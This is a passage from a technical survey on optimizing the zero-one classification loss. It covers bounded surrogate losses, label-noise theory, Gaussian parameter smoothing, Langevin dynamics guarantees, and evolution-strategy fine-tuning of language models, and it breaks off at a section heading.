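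If $\sigma$ is much smaller than opt, wrong labels can make gradient descent move away from $w^*$. Suppose opt is 1% and an adversary flips every label within 0.0125 of the boundary of some bad halfspace, which is about 1% of Gaussian inputs. With $\sigma = 0.001$, almost the whole gradient at that halfspace comes from flipped labels, so it has the wrong sign. If $\sigma$ is too large, the lemma allows a large angle. The sigmoid also becomes nearly a straight line over the range of the data, which gives it the same weakness as a convex loss. The best choice is a fixed multiple of opt. Under Massart noise, any sufficiently small $\sigma$ works, because the labels near every boundary are still right more often than wrong.

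Since opt is unknown, the algorithm has to search for $\sigma$:

1. For a trial value of $\sigma$, run stochastic gradient descent with fresh examples, rescaling $w$ to length 1 after every step, and keep all the iterates.
2. Repeat for other values of $\sigma$, using binary search over a grid with about $1/\varepsilon$ points.
3. Return the iterate with the fewest mistakes on a fresh sample.

With about $d/\varepsilon^4$ examples, the result has an error of at most $O(\text{opt}) + \varepsilon$ with probability 99%.

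This guarantee requires an assumption on the inputs and has a constant factor in front of opt. Without the assumption, even a crude approximation is hard. With Gaussian inputs, the LWE-based lower bounds suggest that no polynomial-time method can reduce the constant factor to 1. The constant in the proof is also very large. For Gaussian inputs, the lemma requires $\sigma$ to be at least about 34 million times opt, so the theorem describes how the error scales but doesn't predict the error on real data.

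Later algorithms need fewer examples. Racca and colleagues build on a learner from 2022 and reach a constant factor with about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples under Gaussian inputs. Their version is also differentially private, so replacing one training example barely changes the distribution of its output.

Practitioners choose the width differently. Osom, Lopez and colleagues (2026) design a linear rule for deciding which patients with new diabetes to screen for pancreatic cancer in *Developing Performance-Guaranteed Biomarker Combination Rules with Integrated External Information under Practical Constraint*. They reject convex surrogates because they can converge to a worse linear rule when the model is wrong, and replace each step with the Gaussian distribution function $\Phi(s/h)$, where $s$ is the score. The width $h$ is $n^{-1/3}$ times the standard deviation of the scores from an initial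 fit such as logistic regression, so with 1,000 patients it is a tenth of that standard deviation.

This width shrinks as the data grow, whatever the noise level. The global minimum of the smoothed objective then approaches that of the original one, as their statistical theory requires. But the lemma's guarantee about stationary points holds only when the width is large compared with opt, so optimization with a narrow width depends more on a good starting point.

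### The 2026 hypersimplex loss

*Differentiable Zero-One Loss via Hypersimplex Projections* (Gomez, Wang and Tang, 2026) smooths the predictions for a whole batch at once. If a batch of $n$ examples contains $k$ positives, a perfect set of predictions is a list of zeros and ones with exactly $k$ ones. All lists of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$ form a shape called the hypersimplex, and its corners are the lists that contain only zeros and ones.

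The method divides the scores by a temperature $\tau$ and replaces them with the nearest point $\hat y$ of the hypersimplex. To find this point, it subtracts the same number from every scaled score and clips the results to between 0 and 1, choosing the number so that the clipped values add up to $k$. The loss is half the squared distance between $\hat y$ and the true labels $y$. When $\hat y$ is a corner of the hypersimplex, the loss is half the number of entries where $\hat y$ and $y$ differ.

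With scores $(0.1, 1.6, 1)$, $k = 1$ and $\tau = 1$, subtracting 0.8 and clipping to $[0, 1]$ gives $(0, 0.8, 0.2)$. If the third example is the positive one, the loss is 0.64, and a gradient step raises the third score and lowers the second. At $\tau = 0.5$, the result is $(0, 1, 0)$ and the loss is 1, but the gradient is zero because entries at exactly 0 or 1 contribute nothing to it. The loss is Lipschitz for any fixed $\tau$, so it has no jumps, but it still has some of the zero-one loss's flat regions when $\tau$ is small and the scores are far apart.

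For more than two classes, Gomez and colleagues apply the projection to each class separately. They trained a small convolutional network on two image data sets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, with seven batch sizes and five random seeds. The table gives average accuracy on the test images for three of the batch sizes.

| Batch size | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, hypersimplex | Fashion-MNIST, cross-entropy | Fashion-MNIST, hypersimplex |
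|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 88.85% | 89.17% | 94.56% | 94.67% |
| 1,024 | 87.76% | 88.21% | 94.13% | 94.53% |
| 8,192 | 85.41% | 86.48% | 93.38% | 94.15% |

The new loss had the higher average in all 14 comparisons, and the difference was significant at the 10% level in 13. Large batches usually lower accuracy, and the new loss reduced that drop on CIFAR-10 from 3.4 to 2.7 points.

The gains are small and the evidence is weak in places. Each run's score is its highest test accuracy during training, which favours losses whose accuracy fluctuates more. The significance tests compare the new loss only with cross-entropy, so they don't separate the effect of the projection from that of the squared error. The improvement may therefore not come from a closer match to the zero-one loss.

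### Deep networks with noisy labels

The symmetric-loss argument also applies to neural networks, since it holds for any class of classifiers. A common symmetric loss is the mean absolute error between the predicted probabilities and the true label. With two classes, it equals twice the sigmoid loss with $\sigma = 1$. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) notes that such losses tolerate label noise in theory and that cross-entropy does not.

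Bounded losses limit the influence of wrong labels, but they also slow training. If a network gives an example's label a probability of 1%, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the margin is −0.99, but the slope of the sigmoid loss is about −0.01. Under the sigmoid loss, a mislabelled example therefore has little influence, but so does a correctly labelled example that the network has not yet learned. Many proposed losses compromise between noise tolerance and training speed. Generalised cross-entropy, $(1 - p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability of the given label, approaches cross-entropy as $q$ goes to 0 and is proportional to the mean absolute error at $q = 1$. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) modifies several common losses to limit a quantity it calls the variation ratio, and proves that a loss with a small enough ratio is tolerant to noise.

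In the 2026 experiments, networks trained with generalised cross-entropy or a second robust loss gained accuracy quickly early in training, when the correctly labelled examples dominate. Later, in several noise settings, their accuracy levelled off or fell as they gradually fitted the wrong labels. The theorem does not prevent this, because it concerns the average over the random flips at each input. A network large enough to memorise its training set can lower even a symmetric loss by fitting the wrong labels.

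## Random noise in the parameters: smoothing and Langevin sampling

Bounded surrogates smooth the zero-one loss by replacing its step with a curve. Gaussian smoothing leaves the loss as it is, adds random noise to the parameters and averages the resulting error rates:

$$f_\sigma(w) = E_z\big[f(w+z)\big], \qquad z \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Each coordinate of $z$ is an independent Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. When $w$ is close to a wall of its cell, some of the perturbed weight vectors land on the other side, so the average includes the risk of the neighbouring cell. As $w$ crosses the wall, $f_\sigma$ therefore changes gradually, whereas $f$ jumps.

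For a halfspace, the average has a closed form. Adding $z$ to the weights changes the margin of an example by $y\langle z, x\rangle$, which is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma\|x\|$. The prediction is wrong when the new margin is negative, so the smoothed loss is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{y\langle w, x\rangle}{\sigma\|x\|}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the Gaussian distribution function. Take the weights $(2,-1)$ and the input $(1,3)$ from the first section, with true label +1 and margin −1. The zero-one loss is 1, and with $\sigma = 0.5$ the smoothed loss is about 0.74. Its gradient is about $-0.21\,x$, so gradient descent adds a multiple of $x$ to the weights, as the Perceptron does.

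Smoothing the parameters of a halfspace is therefore the same as using an S-shaped surrogate loss, except that the formula divides each margin by the norm of the input. Networks with several layers have no such formula, so the average must be estimated by sampling.

Unlike the raw risk, the smoothed risk depends on the length of $w$. Since $f(cw) = f(w)$ for every $c > 0$, we have $f_\sigma(cw) = f_{\sigma/c}(w)$. Doubling the weights halves the effective noise, so gradient descent could undo the smoothing by making $w$ longer. Most methods for halfspaces therefore fix or limit the length of $w$.

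### A gradient from loss values

To differentiate $f_\sigma$, write $u = w + z$ and let $p$ be the density of $z$:

$$f_\sigma(w) = \int f(u)\,p(u-w)\,du.$$

The variable $w$ now appears only in the Gaussian density, which is smooth, so moving the derivative inside the integral is legitimate. The gradient of $p(u-w)$ with respect to $w$ is $p(u-w)\,(u-w)/\sigma^2$. Hence

$$\nabla f_\sigma(w) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}E\big[z\,f(w+z)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}E\big[z\,(f(w+z) - f(w))\big].$$

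The second equality holds because $z$ averages to zero. Replacing $f$ with the loss $\ell$ on one random training example gives the estimate

$$g = \frac{z}{\sigma^2}\big(\ell(w+z) - \ell(w)\big).$$

Its average over $z$ and the choice of example is exactly $\nabla f_\sigma(w)$, and computing it takes two loss values and no derivatives. Methods that use only function values are called zeroth-order methods, and the zero-one loss suits them well. According to *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026), the loss on a random example is an unbiased estimate of the risk, with a squared error of at most 1.

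In the five-point example, plain gradient descent could not leave $t = 4.6$, where the risk is 0.4. With $\sigma = 1$, the draw $z = 0.6$ gives $t = 5.2$, where the risk is 0.6, so the gradient estimate is $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$. The draw $z = -0.8$ gives $t = 3.8$, where the risk is 0.2, so the estimate is $-0.8 \times (-0.2) = 0.16$. Both estimates are positive, so a descent step with either one lowers the threshold. The exact gradient of $f_\sigma$ at 4.6 is about 0.12.

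The smoothed risk also satisfies the smoothness assumption that the zero-one risk violates. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, recall that $f_\sigma$ is smooth with constant $2/\sigma^2$ even when $f$ has jumps. Gradient descent on $f_\sigma$ therefore reaches a point with a small gradient in a number of steps proportional to $1/\sigma^2$.

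As with a steep sigmoid, the gradient can still be tiny at a bad point far from any jump. *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport* (2026) notes that if the noise has bounded size, the gradient is exactly zero wherever all the perturbed parameters stay on one plateau. The paper bounds the time to reach a successful region, but only by assuming that every step has at least some fixed probability of getting there. Its training method could fail to detect a target within reach of a single step.

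### The variance of the estimate

The estimate is unbiased but very noisy. Suppose the inputs are uniform on a sphere in $d = 100$ dimensions, the labels are clean, $w$ has length 1 and $\sigma = 0.01$. The noise vector then has length about 0.1 and turns $w$ by about 0.1 radians, which changes the prediction on about 3% of inputs. On those inputs the estimate has length about $\sqrt{d}/\sigma = 1{,}000$. On the other 97% the two losses are equal, so the estimate is zero.

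These estimates average to a gradient of length about 0.32, the slope $1/\pi$ of the population risk. Averaging about 300,000 of them brings the typical error down to the size of the gradient. With $\sigma = 0.001$ it takes about three million, because fewer predictions change and each change produces a vector ten times longer.

Subtracting $\ell(w)$ matters because, without it, every misclassified example would contribute a vector of length 1,000 on nearly every draw, even if the noise did not change the loss.

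### The five-point example, smoothed

With noise in the threshold, the smoothed risk of the five-point example is

$$f_\sigma(t) = \tfrac{1}{5}\left[\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1-t}{\sigma}\right) + \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{3-t}{\sigma}\right) + \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{t-2}{\sigma}\right) + \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{t-4}{\sigma}\right) + \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{t-5}{\sigma}\right)\right].$$

| Threshold $t$ | True risk | Smoothed, $\sigma = 0.3$ | Smoothed, $\sigma = 1$ |
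|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.219 | 0.311 |
| 2.27 | 0.4 | 0.362 | 0.304 |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.381 | 0.305 |
| 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.219 | 0.325 |

More smoothing removes false minima but increases the bias. At $\sigma = 0.3$ a barrier still separates two minima, near 1.5 and 3.5, both in the intervals with the lowest true risk. At $\sigma = 1$ the barrier is gone and a single minimum remains, near $t = 2.27$. Gradient descent finds it from any starting point, but the true risk there is 0.4, twice the lowest possible.

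One remedy is to start with a large $\sigma$ and shrink it during the optimisation, which is called Gaussian homotopy. In this example, the minimum moves from 2.27 at $\sigma = 1$ to just under 2 at $\sigma = 0.9$, 1.70 at $\sigma = 0.8$ and 1.5 at $\sigma = 0.3$. A second minimum has appeared on the right by $\sigma = 0.8$, but a method that follows the first one ends at a threshold with the lowest risk.

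There is no such guarantee in general, because smoothing preserves wide valleys better than narrow ones, and the path may lead to a wide valley that is not the deepest. Earlier theorems for Gaussian homotopy guarantee only a stationary point and assume a smooth objective. According to *Probabilistic Smoothing with Ratio-Monotone Transforms for Global Optimization* (2026), the first guarantee of a global optimum for a Gaussian smoothing method came in 2025. That method applies an exponential or a power to the objective before smoothing it, and the number of steps grows like $d^4/\varepsilon^2$. For $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is a trillion steps, ignoring constants.

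### Langevin sampling

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds noise to the steps themselves. The update is

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\,g_k + \sqrt{2\eta/\xi}\;u_k, \qquad u_k \sim N(0, I),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $g_k$ is a stochastic gradient and $\xi$ is the inverse temperature, so a larger $\xi$ means less noise. The gradient term is proportional to $\eta$ and the noise to $\sqrt\eta$, so with small steps the noise dominates each individual move. Over many steps the noise partly cancels and the gradient terms add up. In ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the randomness of the gradient is also multiplied by $\eta$, so it is much weaker when the steps are small.

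If $f$ has a gradient, SGLD with small steps eventually visits each region of parameter space in proportion to the integral of $e^{-\xi f(w)}$ over it. In the five-point example with thresholds from 0 to 6, the two best intervals make up a third of the range, but they have 82% of the probability under this distribution when $\xi = 10$ and 99.6% when $\xi = 30$.

SGLD would not produce this distribution if it ran on the raw zero-one risk. All the gradients would be zero, the update would be a pure random walk, and the walk would spend only a third of its time in the best intervals. Zhang and colleagues therefore run SGLD on the smoothed risk $f_\sigma$:

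1. Start at a random point in the allowed region of parameters.
2. Draw a training example and a noise vector $z$, and compute the estimate $g$ from two loss values.
3. Make the Langevin update. Cancel it if the new point is outside the allowed region or too far from the old one.
4. After the last step, return the point with the lowest risk among all those visited.

### Reaching a good region without converging

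Convergence to the distribution $e^{-\xi f}$ can take exponentially long. The distribution concentrates near the minimum only if $\xi$ is large. For a quadratic bowl in $d$ dimensions, the average excess over the minimum is $d/(2\xi)$, so an accuracy of 0.01 in 10 dimensions requires $\xi = 500$. But leaving a valley of depth $h$ takes time at least of order $e^{c\xi h}$ for some constant $c > 0$. With $c = 1$, $\xi = 500$ and $h = 0.1$, that is $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

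Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by not requiring convergence. Step 4 returns the best point visited, so the algorithm only has to enter a good region once. In the five-point example, the walk needs to reach just one of the two good valleys, whereas convergence would require it to cross between them often enough to spend equal time in each.

Their analysis measures how easily the walk leaves a bad region $V$. Let $\mu$ be the distribution proportional to $e^{-\xi f}$, and for a set $A$ inside $V$, let $A_\epsilon$ be $A$ together with all points within a distance $\epsilon$ of it. The restricted Cheeger constant is

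$$C_{\xi f}(V) = \liminf_{\epsilon \to 0}\; \inf_{A \subset V}\; \frac{\mu(A_\epsilon) - \mu(A)}{\epsilon\,\mu(A)}.$$

The numerator divided by $\epsilon$ is the probability on the surface of $A$, so the constant is the smallest ratio of surface to volume for any set of bad points. In one dimension, if $f$ rises with slope $s$ all the way from the good region into $V$, the constant is $\xi s$, and the walk leaves $V$ quickly. If a hill of height $h$ separates a bad valley from the good region, little probability lies on top of the hill, so the constant is only of order $e^{-\xi h}$.

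With $U$ as the good region and $V$ as everything else, Zhang and colleagues prove that SGLD gets close to $U$, with high probability, within a number of steps that is at most a polynomial divided by

$$\min\{1, C_{\xi f}(V)\}^4.$$

To show that the constant is large, it is enough to find a direction of escape at every bad point. For example, let $U$ be the points where a smooth $f$ has a gradient shorter than $\varepsilon$. Outside $U$ the negative gradient serves as the escape direction, and the constant is at least $\xi\varepsilon^2/(2G)$ provided that

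$$\xi \ge \frac{2L}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $G$ bounds the length of the gradient, and $L$ bounds the sum of the absolute curvatures over all $d$ principal directions. The condition on $\xi$ ensures that the gradient outweighs the tendency of random noise to spread the walk out.

### Stability under small changes to the risk

Because of the false minima in the zero-one risk $f$, a direct bound for $f$ would be poor. But the Cheeger constant depends on the values of $f$ and not on its slope. If $f$ and $F$ differ by at most $\nu$ everywhere, each probability in the ratio changes by a factor of at most $e^{\xi\nu}$, and therefore

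$$C_{\xi f}(V) \ge e^{-2\xi\nu}\,C_{\xi F}(V).$$

If $\xi \le 1/\nu$, the factor is at least $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$. If $F$ never rises along some path to a better region, $f$ can rise by at most $2\nu$ along that path. A walk at inverse temperature $1/\nu$ crosses a barrier of that height with only a constant-factor delay.

The smoothed risk $f_\sigma$ can be up to $2\nu$ from $F$ in the theorem, so the factor becomes $e^{-4}$. The bound on the number of steps contains the fourth power of the constant, so it grows by a factor of up to $e^{16}$, or about nine million. That factor does not depend on the dimension, so the bound remains polynomial, but it is of little use for estimating practical running times.

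The inverse temperature must now be at least $2L/\varepsilon^2$ for the walk to make progress on $F$, and at most $1/\nu$ for the false minima of $f$ to have little effect on the walk. Both conditions can hold only if $\nu \le \varepsilon^2/(2L)$, so the sample must be large enough to bring $f$ that close to $F$.

### The theorem for the zero-one loss

Zhang and colleagues apply this to homogeneous halfspaces with inputs uniform on the unit sphere. An unknown unit vector $w^*$ determines the true label of each input $x$, and the observed label is wrong with probability $(1 - q(x))/2$. The quantity $q(x)$ is the probability of a correct label minus the probability of a wrong one. It may vary in an unknown way as long as

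$$q(x) \ge q_0\,|\langle w^*, x\rangle|$$

for some constant $q_0$ between 0 and 1. An input on the true boundary may have a coin toss for a label, and labels must become more reliable with distance from it. This is slightly more general than Massart noise. If flip probabilities never exceed $\eta$, the condition holds with $q_0 = 1 - 2\eta$, so 30% noise gives $q_0 = 0.4$.

Even $q_0 = 1$ allows a lot of noise in high dimensions, where most inputs lie close to any given boundary. With $d = 100$, a typical input is about 0.1 from the boundary, and its label may be wrong up to 45% of the time.

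The theorem states that, with about

$$n \approx \frac{d^4}{q_0^2\,\varepsilon^4}$$

examples, ignoring logarithms, SGLD on the smoothed risk returns a halfspace with population risk at most opt $+\ \varepsilon$, with high probability and in polynomial time. It searches among weight vectors with lengths between 1/2 and 1.

The proof works because $F$ decreases as $w$ turns towards $w^*$ from any direction except the exact opposite. When the boundary turns away from $w^*$ and crosses an input, the probability of error there rises from $(1-q)/2$ to $(1+q)/2$, an increase of $q$. The slope of $F$ is therefore the noiseless slope $1/\pi$ times the average of $q$ over the inputs being crossed. At an angle of 30 degrees with $d = 100$ and $q_0 = 1$, the slope is at least 0.02 per radian, compared with 0.318 for clean labels.

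The previous best result for this setting, by Awasthi and co-authors in 2015, required $q(x) \ge 1 - 3.6 \times 10^{-6}$ for every input, which allows at most 1.8 wrong labels in a million on average. SGLD handles any constant noise rate below one half. Minimising a narrow sigmoid loss, as in the previous section, also works under Massart noise, and for a wider range of input distributions.

The theorem requires far too many examples to be practical. With $d = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $q_0 = 0.4$, its formula gives about 600 million, while uniform convergence needs about $d/\varepsilon^2 = 1{,}000$. Both figures ignore constants.

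### How large a gap between f and F is tolerable

Jin and colleagues ask whether the large Langevin noise is necessary. They run stochastic gradient descent on $f_\sigma$, using batches of the same estimates and adding only a small random perturbation to each step to escape saddle points. They assume smoothness only of $F$, whose Hessian is Lipschitz with constant $\rho$, and they look for approximate local minima of $F$.

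Their choice of $\sigma$ balances two errors. Smoothing over a wide radius blurs the true shape of $F$, while a narrow radius lets through the differences between $f$ and $F$. Up to constants, the gradient of $f_\sigma$ differs from that of $F$ by at most $\rho d\sigma^2 + \nu/\sigma$, and the Hessian by at most $\rho\sqrt{d}\,\sigma + \nu/\sigma^2$. An approximate local minimum tolerates a gradient error of about $\varepsilon$ and a curvature error of about $\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}$. Setting $\sigma = \sqrt{\varepsilon/(\rho d)}$ brings the blurring terms down to these levels. The term $\nu/\sigma^2$ equals $\nu\rho d/\varepsilon$, and it stays below $\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}$ if

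$$\nu \le \frac{1}{d}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^3}{\rho}}.$$

The condition on the curvature, which the method needs in order to avoid saddle points, is thus stricter than the one on the gradient.

Jin and colleagues calculate that SGLD tolerates a gap of only about $\varepsilon^2/d^8$. Zhang and colleagues report $\varepsilon^2$, but they measure changes in the Hessian by the sum of its singular values, which can be $d$ times the largest one. Jin and colleagues use the largest one for both methods, so their figures can be compared. With $d = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\rho = 1$, stochastic gradient descent tolerates a gap of about 0.003 and SGLD one of $10^{-10}$. Since $\nu$ is about $\sqrt{d/n}$, the sample sizes needed are about a million and $10^{21}$.

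Jin and colleagues also prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm that evaluates $f$ a polynomial number of times can tolerate a larger gap. In high dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, and the square of its component along the fixed direction is only about $1/d$. If $F$ curves downwards along one hidden direction, a random query sees about $1/d$ of the drop, and a gap of that size is enough to conceal it. Exponentially many queries can search all directions, but then another limit applies:

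| Gap between $f$ and $F$ (for $\rho = 1$, ignoring logarithms) | Finding an approximate local minimum of $F$ |
|---|---|
| up to $\varepsilon^{1.5}/d$ | possible with polynomially many queries |
| between $\varepsilon^{1.5}/d$ and $\varepsilon^{1.5}$ | possible, but may need more than polynomially many queries |
| well above $\varepsilon^{1.5}$ | impossible in the worst case |

### When the assumptions fail

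These theorems assume that the population risk $F$ is smooth, or at least Lipschitz, which is reasonable when the inputs have a smooth density. If every feature is binary, there are only finitely many possible inputs, so $F$ is a step function, and more data does not remove its plateaus. Even for uniform inputs on a sphere, $F$ has a kink at the minimum when the labels are clean, so the theorem of Jin and colleagues does not apply there directly. Zhang and colleagues need only a Lipschitz $F$ and prove the bound on the Cheeger constant separately for this case.

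Uniform closeness is the harder condition to meet in practice. Suppose a network with a million parameters makes no training mistakes and has a 5% error rate on new data. Then $f$ and $F$ differ by at least 0.05 at those parameters. With $d = 10^6$ and $\rho = 1$, the result of Jin and colleagues allows a gap of $\nu = 0.05$ only if $\varepsilon$ is at least about 1,400. A guarantee that the gradient norm is below 1,400 is useless for a function with values between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis does not apply to models whose training risk can fall far below the population risk, though they note that such models are often easier to optimise in practice.

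The zero-one theorem also depends on a specific input distribution. For arbitrary inputs and adversarial noise, finding even a crude approximation to the best halfspace is NP-hard, so the theorem cannot be extended to that case unless P = NP. Smoothing still gives a usable gradient in that case, but $F$ itself may have bad local minima. Neither method is guaranteed to escape those in polynomial time, since the theorems cover only minima that the sample creates.

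### Newer theory for discontinuous objectives

*Langevin for Nonconvex Optimization* (Naldi, Rando and colleagues, 2026) gives the first explicit bounds on the time that Langevin methods using only function values need to reach a global minimum. The bounds assume that the objective is smooth and that, far from the origin, its negative gradient points back toward the origin. The zero-one risk satisfies neither condition, but the smoothed risk $f_\sigma$ plus a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ satisfies both, because $f_\sigma$ is smooth and its gradient has norm at most about $0.4/\sigma$.

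With exact gradients, their bound on the number of steps is about

$$\frac{\xi^2\,d\;C^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $C$ is the log-Sobolev constant, which measures how slowly the walk approaches its long-run distribution. An influential earlier analysis had $C^5$ in place of $C^2$. This is a large improvement because $C$ can grow exponentially with $\xi$ and $d$. It remains very large, however. Since a risk lies between 0 and 1, a standard perturbation argument limits $C$ to about $e^\xi$ for the penalised smoothed risk, and $\xi = 500$ makes that about $10^{217}$. The guarantee covers every data set, including the NP-hard ones, so some cost of this kind is to be expected.

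Other recent theorems allow rougher functions but still require the function to be continuous. *The Performance Of The Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm Without Smoothness Assumptions* (2025) covers non-convex functions whose gradient jumps, provided that adding a large enough quadratic makes them convex. Convex functions on the whole space are continuous, so this condition excludes the zero-one risk. *Zeroth-Order Non-smooth Non-convex Optimization via Gaussian Smoothing* (2025) proves that, for Lipschitz objectives, a method using only noisy function values converges to a neighbourhood of the Clarke stationary points.

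*Convergence of a class of gradient-free optimisation schemes* does cover functions with jumps. The noise level $\sigma_n$ and the step size both shrink during the optimisation, and the noise must shrink slowly relative to the steps. For example, the noise variance can fall like $n^{-0.2}$ and the step size like $n^{-0.5}$. Under such schedules the gradient of $f_{\sigma_n}$ at the current point tends to zero. Every local minimum of $f$ is also the limit of some sequence of points along which this gradient tends to zero, so if the parameters converge, their limit is a candidate for a local minimum.

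This conclusion is weak for the empirical zero-one risk, because every point inside a cell is a non-strict local minimum, and the smoothed gradient there tends to zero as $\sigma$ shrinks, even if the cell's risk is high. The method can therefore stop in any cell without contradicting the theorem. Whether it finds a cell with low risk depends on the steps it takes while $\sigma$ is still large enough for the gradient to be informative.

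The paper's experiment suggests that this can work well. The program trained a linear score on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of clothing, to rank T-shirts above all other items. The zero-one loss on pairs counted how often a T-shirt scored lower than another item. Each step used 1,000 pairs and 1,024 noise vectors. The program kept the weights on a sphere, because zero weights would tie every pair and give a loss of zero. In ten runs, the loss on held-out images settled after about 1,000 steps. The program also rescaled the loss at each step and used a slightly biased gradient estimate, and the convergence theorem doesn't cover either of these changes.

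### Parameter noise in language models

The largest experiments with this kind of estimator fine-tune language models. *Evolution of Optimization Methods* attributes the recent revival of zeroth-order methods largely to the memory required by backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a network. Zeroth-order methods only evaluate the model, so they don't need that memory.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, add Gaussian noise to all the parameters of a model, billions in some cases, and score each perturbed copy on a set of problems. They convert the scores $R_i$ to z-scores $Z_i$ by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The update is

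$$\Delta w = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim N(0, I),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $N$ the number of copies. This is the smoothing estimate with a different baseline and scale. The copies always choose their most likely next word, so their accuracy is a step function of the parameters.

They tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Thirty copies were enough, with the same settings for every model, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more on much smaller models. The table compares the resulting accuracy with the best of three runs of reinforcement learning, which trains on sampled answers using gradients.

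| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning | Parameter noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The variance calculation above implies that 30 estimates should be far too few. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the estimated direction is poor. In a simplified model with a linear reward, the part of the update perpendicular to the gradient is $\sqrt{(d-1)/N}$ times as long as the part along it, which is a factor of about 15,000 for seven billion parameters and 30 copies. The paper also reports that for most of training on Countdown and Sudoku puzzles, all 30 copies performed worse than the model they came from, yet the model kept improving.

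The lengths of the steps help explain this. With their settings, $\sigma = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.0005$, each copy is about 84 units from the current model, and the update is about 7.6 units long. The damage from moving in a random direction grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the update does about 1/120 as much damage as a copy. Its expected progress along the gradient is $\alpha$, which is half the typical size $\sigma$ of a single copy's component in that direction. The copies are also almost exactly the same distance from the current model, so the damage is similar for all of them. It largely cancels when the z-scores compare the copies, and the remaining differences indicate which directions are better.

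Reducing the noise to $\sigma = 0.0001$ gave better copies, some of which beat the current model, but accuracy improved much more slowly than at 0.001. Finite differences on the circle have the same problem, because a small move crosses too few examples to reveal the slope. Averaging the copies also mattered. Moving the model a short distance towards the best of the 30 copies worked, but significantly less well than using the weighted average. The curves show performance on the training problems, so they demonstrate successful optimisation but not better results on new puzzles.

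Cho and Han examine the plateaus directly. They compare pairs of models, $w + \sigma\epsilon$ and $w - \sigma\epsilon$, on a batch of $B$ questions with right-or-wrong scoring. If both models answer the same number correctly, the pair gives no signal. They approximate the probability of such a tie by

$$q \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{4\pi B\,p_0(1-p_0)(1-\rho)}},$$

where $p_0$ is the accuracy of the unperturbed model and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results on the same question. The formula comes from treating the difference in the number of correct answers as Gaussian, with variance $2Bp_0(1-p_0)(1-\rho)$, and taking its density at zero.

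The formula gives a tie probability of 0.19 for batches of 16 questions and a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 47% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The measured frequency was also 0.19. At this rate, both of two pairs tie in about 4% of steps. With a continuous loss such as cross-entropy, exact ties have probability zero.

Training with two pairs collapsed because Cho and Han normalised with z-scores. Two numbers have z-scores of the same size whether they differ by one question or by ten, so a nearly uninformative comparison produces a full-sized step. Without normalisation, the same model improved to about 55%. A model with half a billion parameters and 31% accuracy avoided collapse on GSM8K but did not improve, even though it had a usable signal.

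## Random predictions: PAC-Bayes bounds and binary rewards

The methods of the previous section use noise to find good parameters and then return a fixed classifier. A classifier can also keep the noise and make random predictions. Its expected zero-one loss is then a smooth function of the probabilities it uses, so gradient descent on that function reduces its expected training error without a surrogate loss.

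### Random weights and random labels

A classifier can draw a new weight vector for every prediction from a distribution $Q$, such as a Gaussian centred at $w$. With the Gaussian, its expected training error is the smoothed risk $f_\sigma(w)$. In the five-point example, the smoothed risk at the threshold 2.27 is about 0.3, so a random threshold centred there misclassifies about 30% of the training points on average.

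The other option is to keep the weights fixed and sample the label from the probabilities the model computes. If the label +1 has probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$ at score $s$, the classifier mislabels an example of margin $m$ with probability $1/(1+e^m)$, which is the sigmoid loss with width 1.

Neither option can beat the best fixed classifier, because an average of error rates is never below the smallest of them.

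### The log-derivative estimator

Let $z$ be the thing the classifier draws (weights or a label), $p_\theta(z)$ its probability under the parameters $\theta$, and $L(z)$ the resulting zero-one loss. The loss of a given draw does not depend on $\theta$, so only the probabilities need differentiating. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$,

$$\nabla_\theta E[L(z)] = \sum_z L(z)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(z) = E\big[L(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z)\big].$$

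Multiplying the loss of one draw by the gradient of its log-probability therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. It doesn't differentiate the loss, so the loss's jumps cause no bias. For Gaussian weights, $\nabla_w\log p$ is the noise vector divided by $\sigma^2$, and the formula becomes the smoothing estimate of the previous section.

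The probabilities always sum to 1, so $\nabla\log p$ averages to zero. Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from the loss therefore leaves the average of the gradient estimate unchanged, and a well-chosen baseline reduces the estimate's variance.

### When the correct label has a low probability

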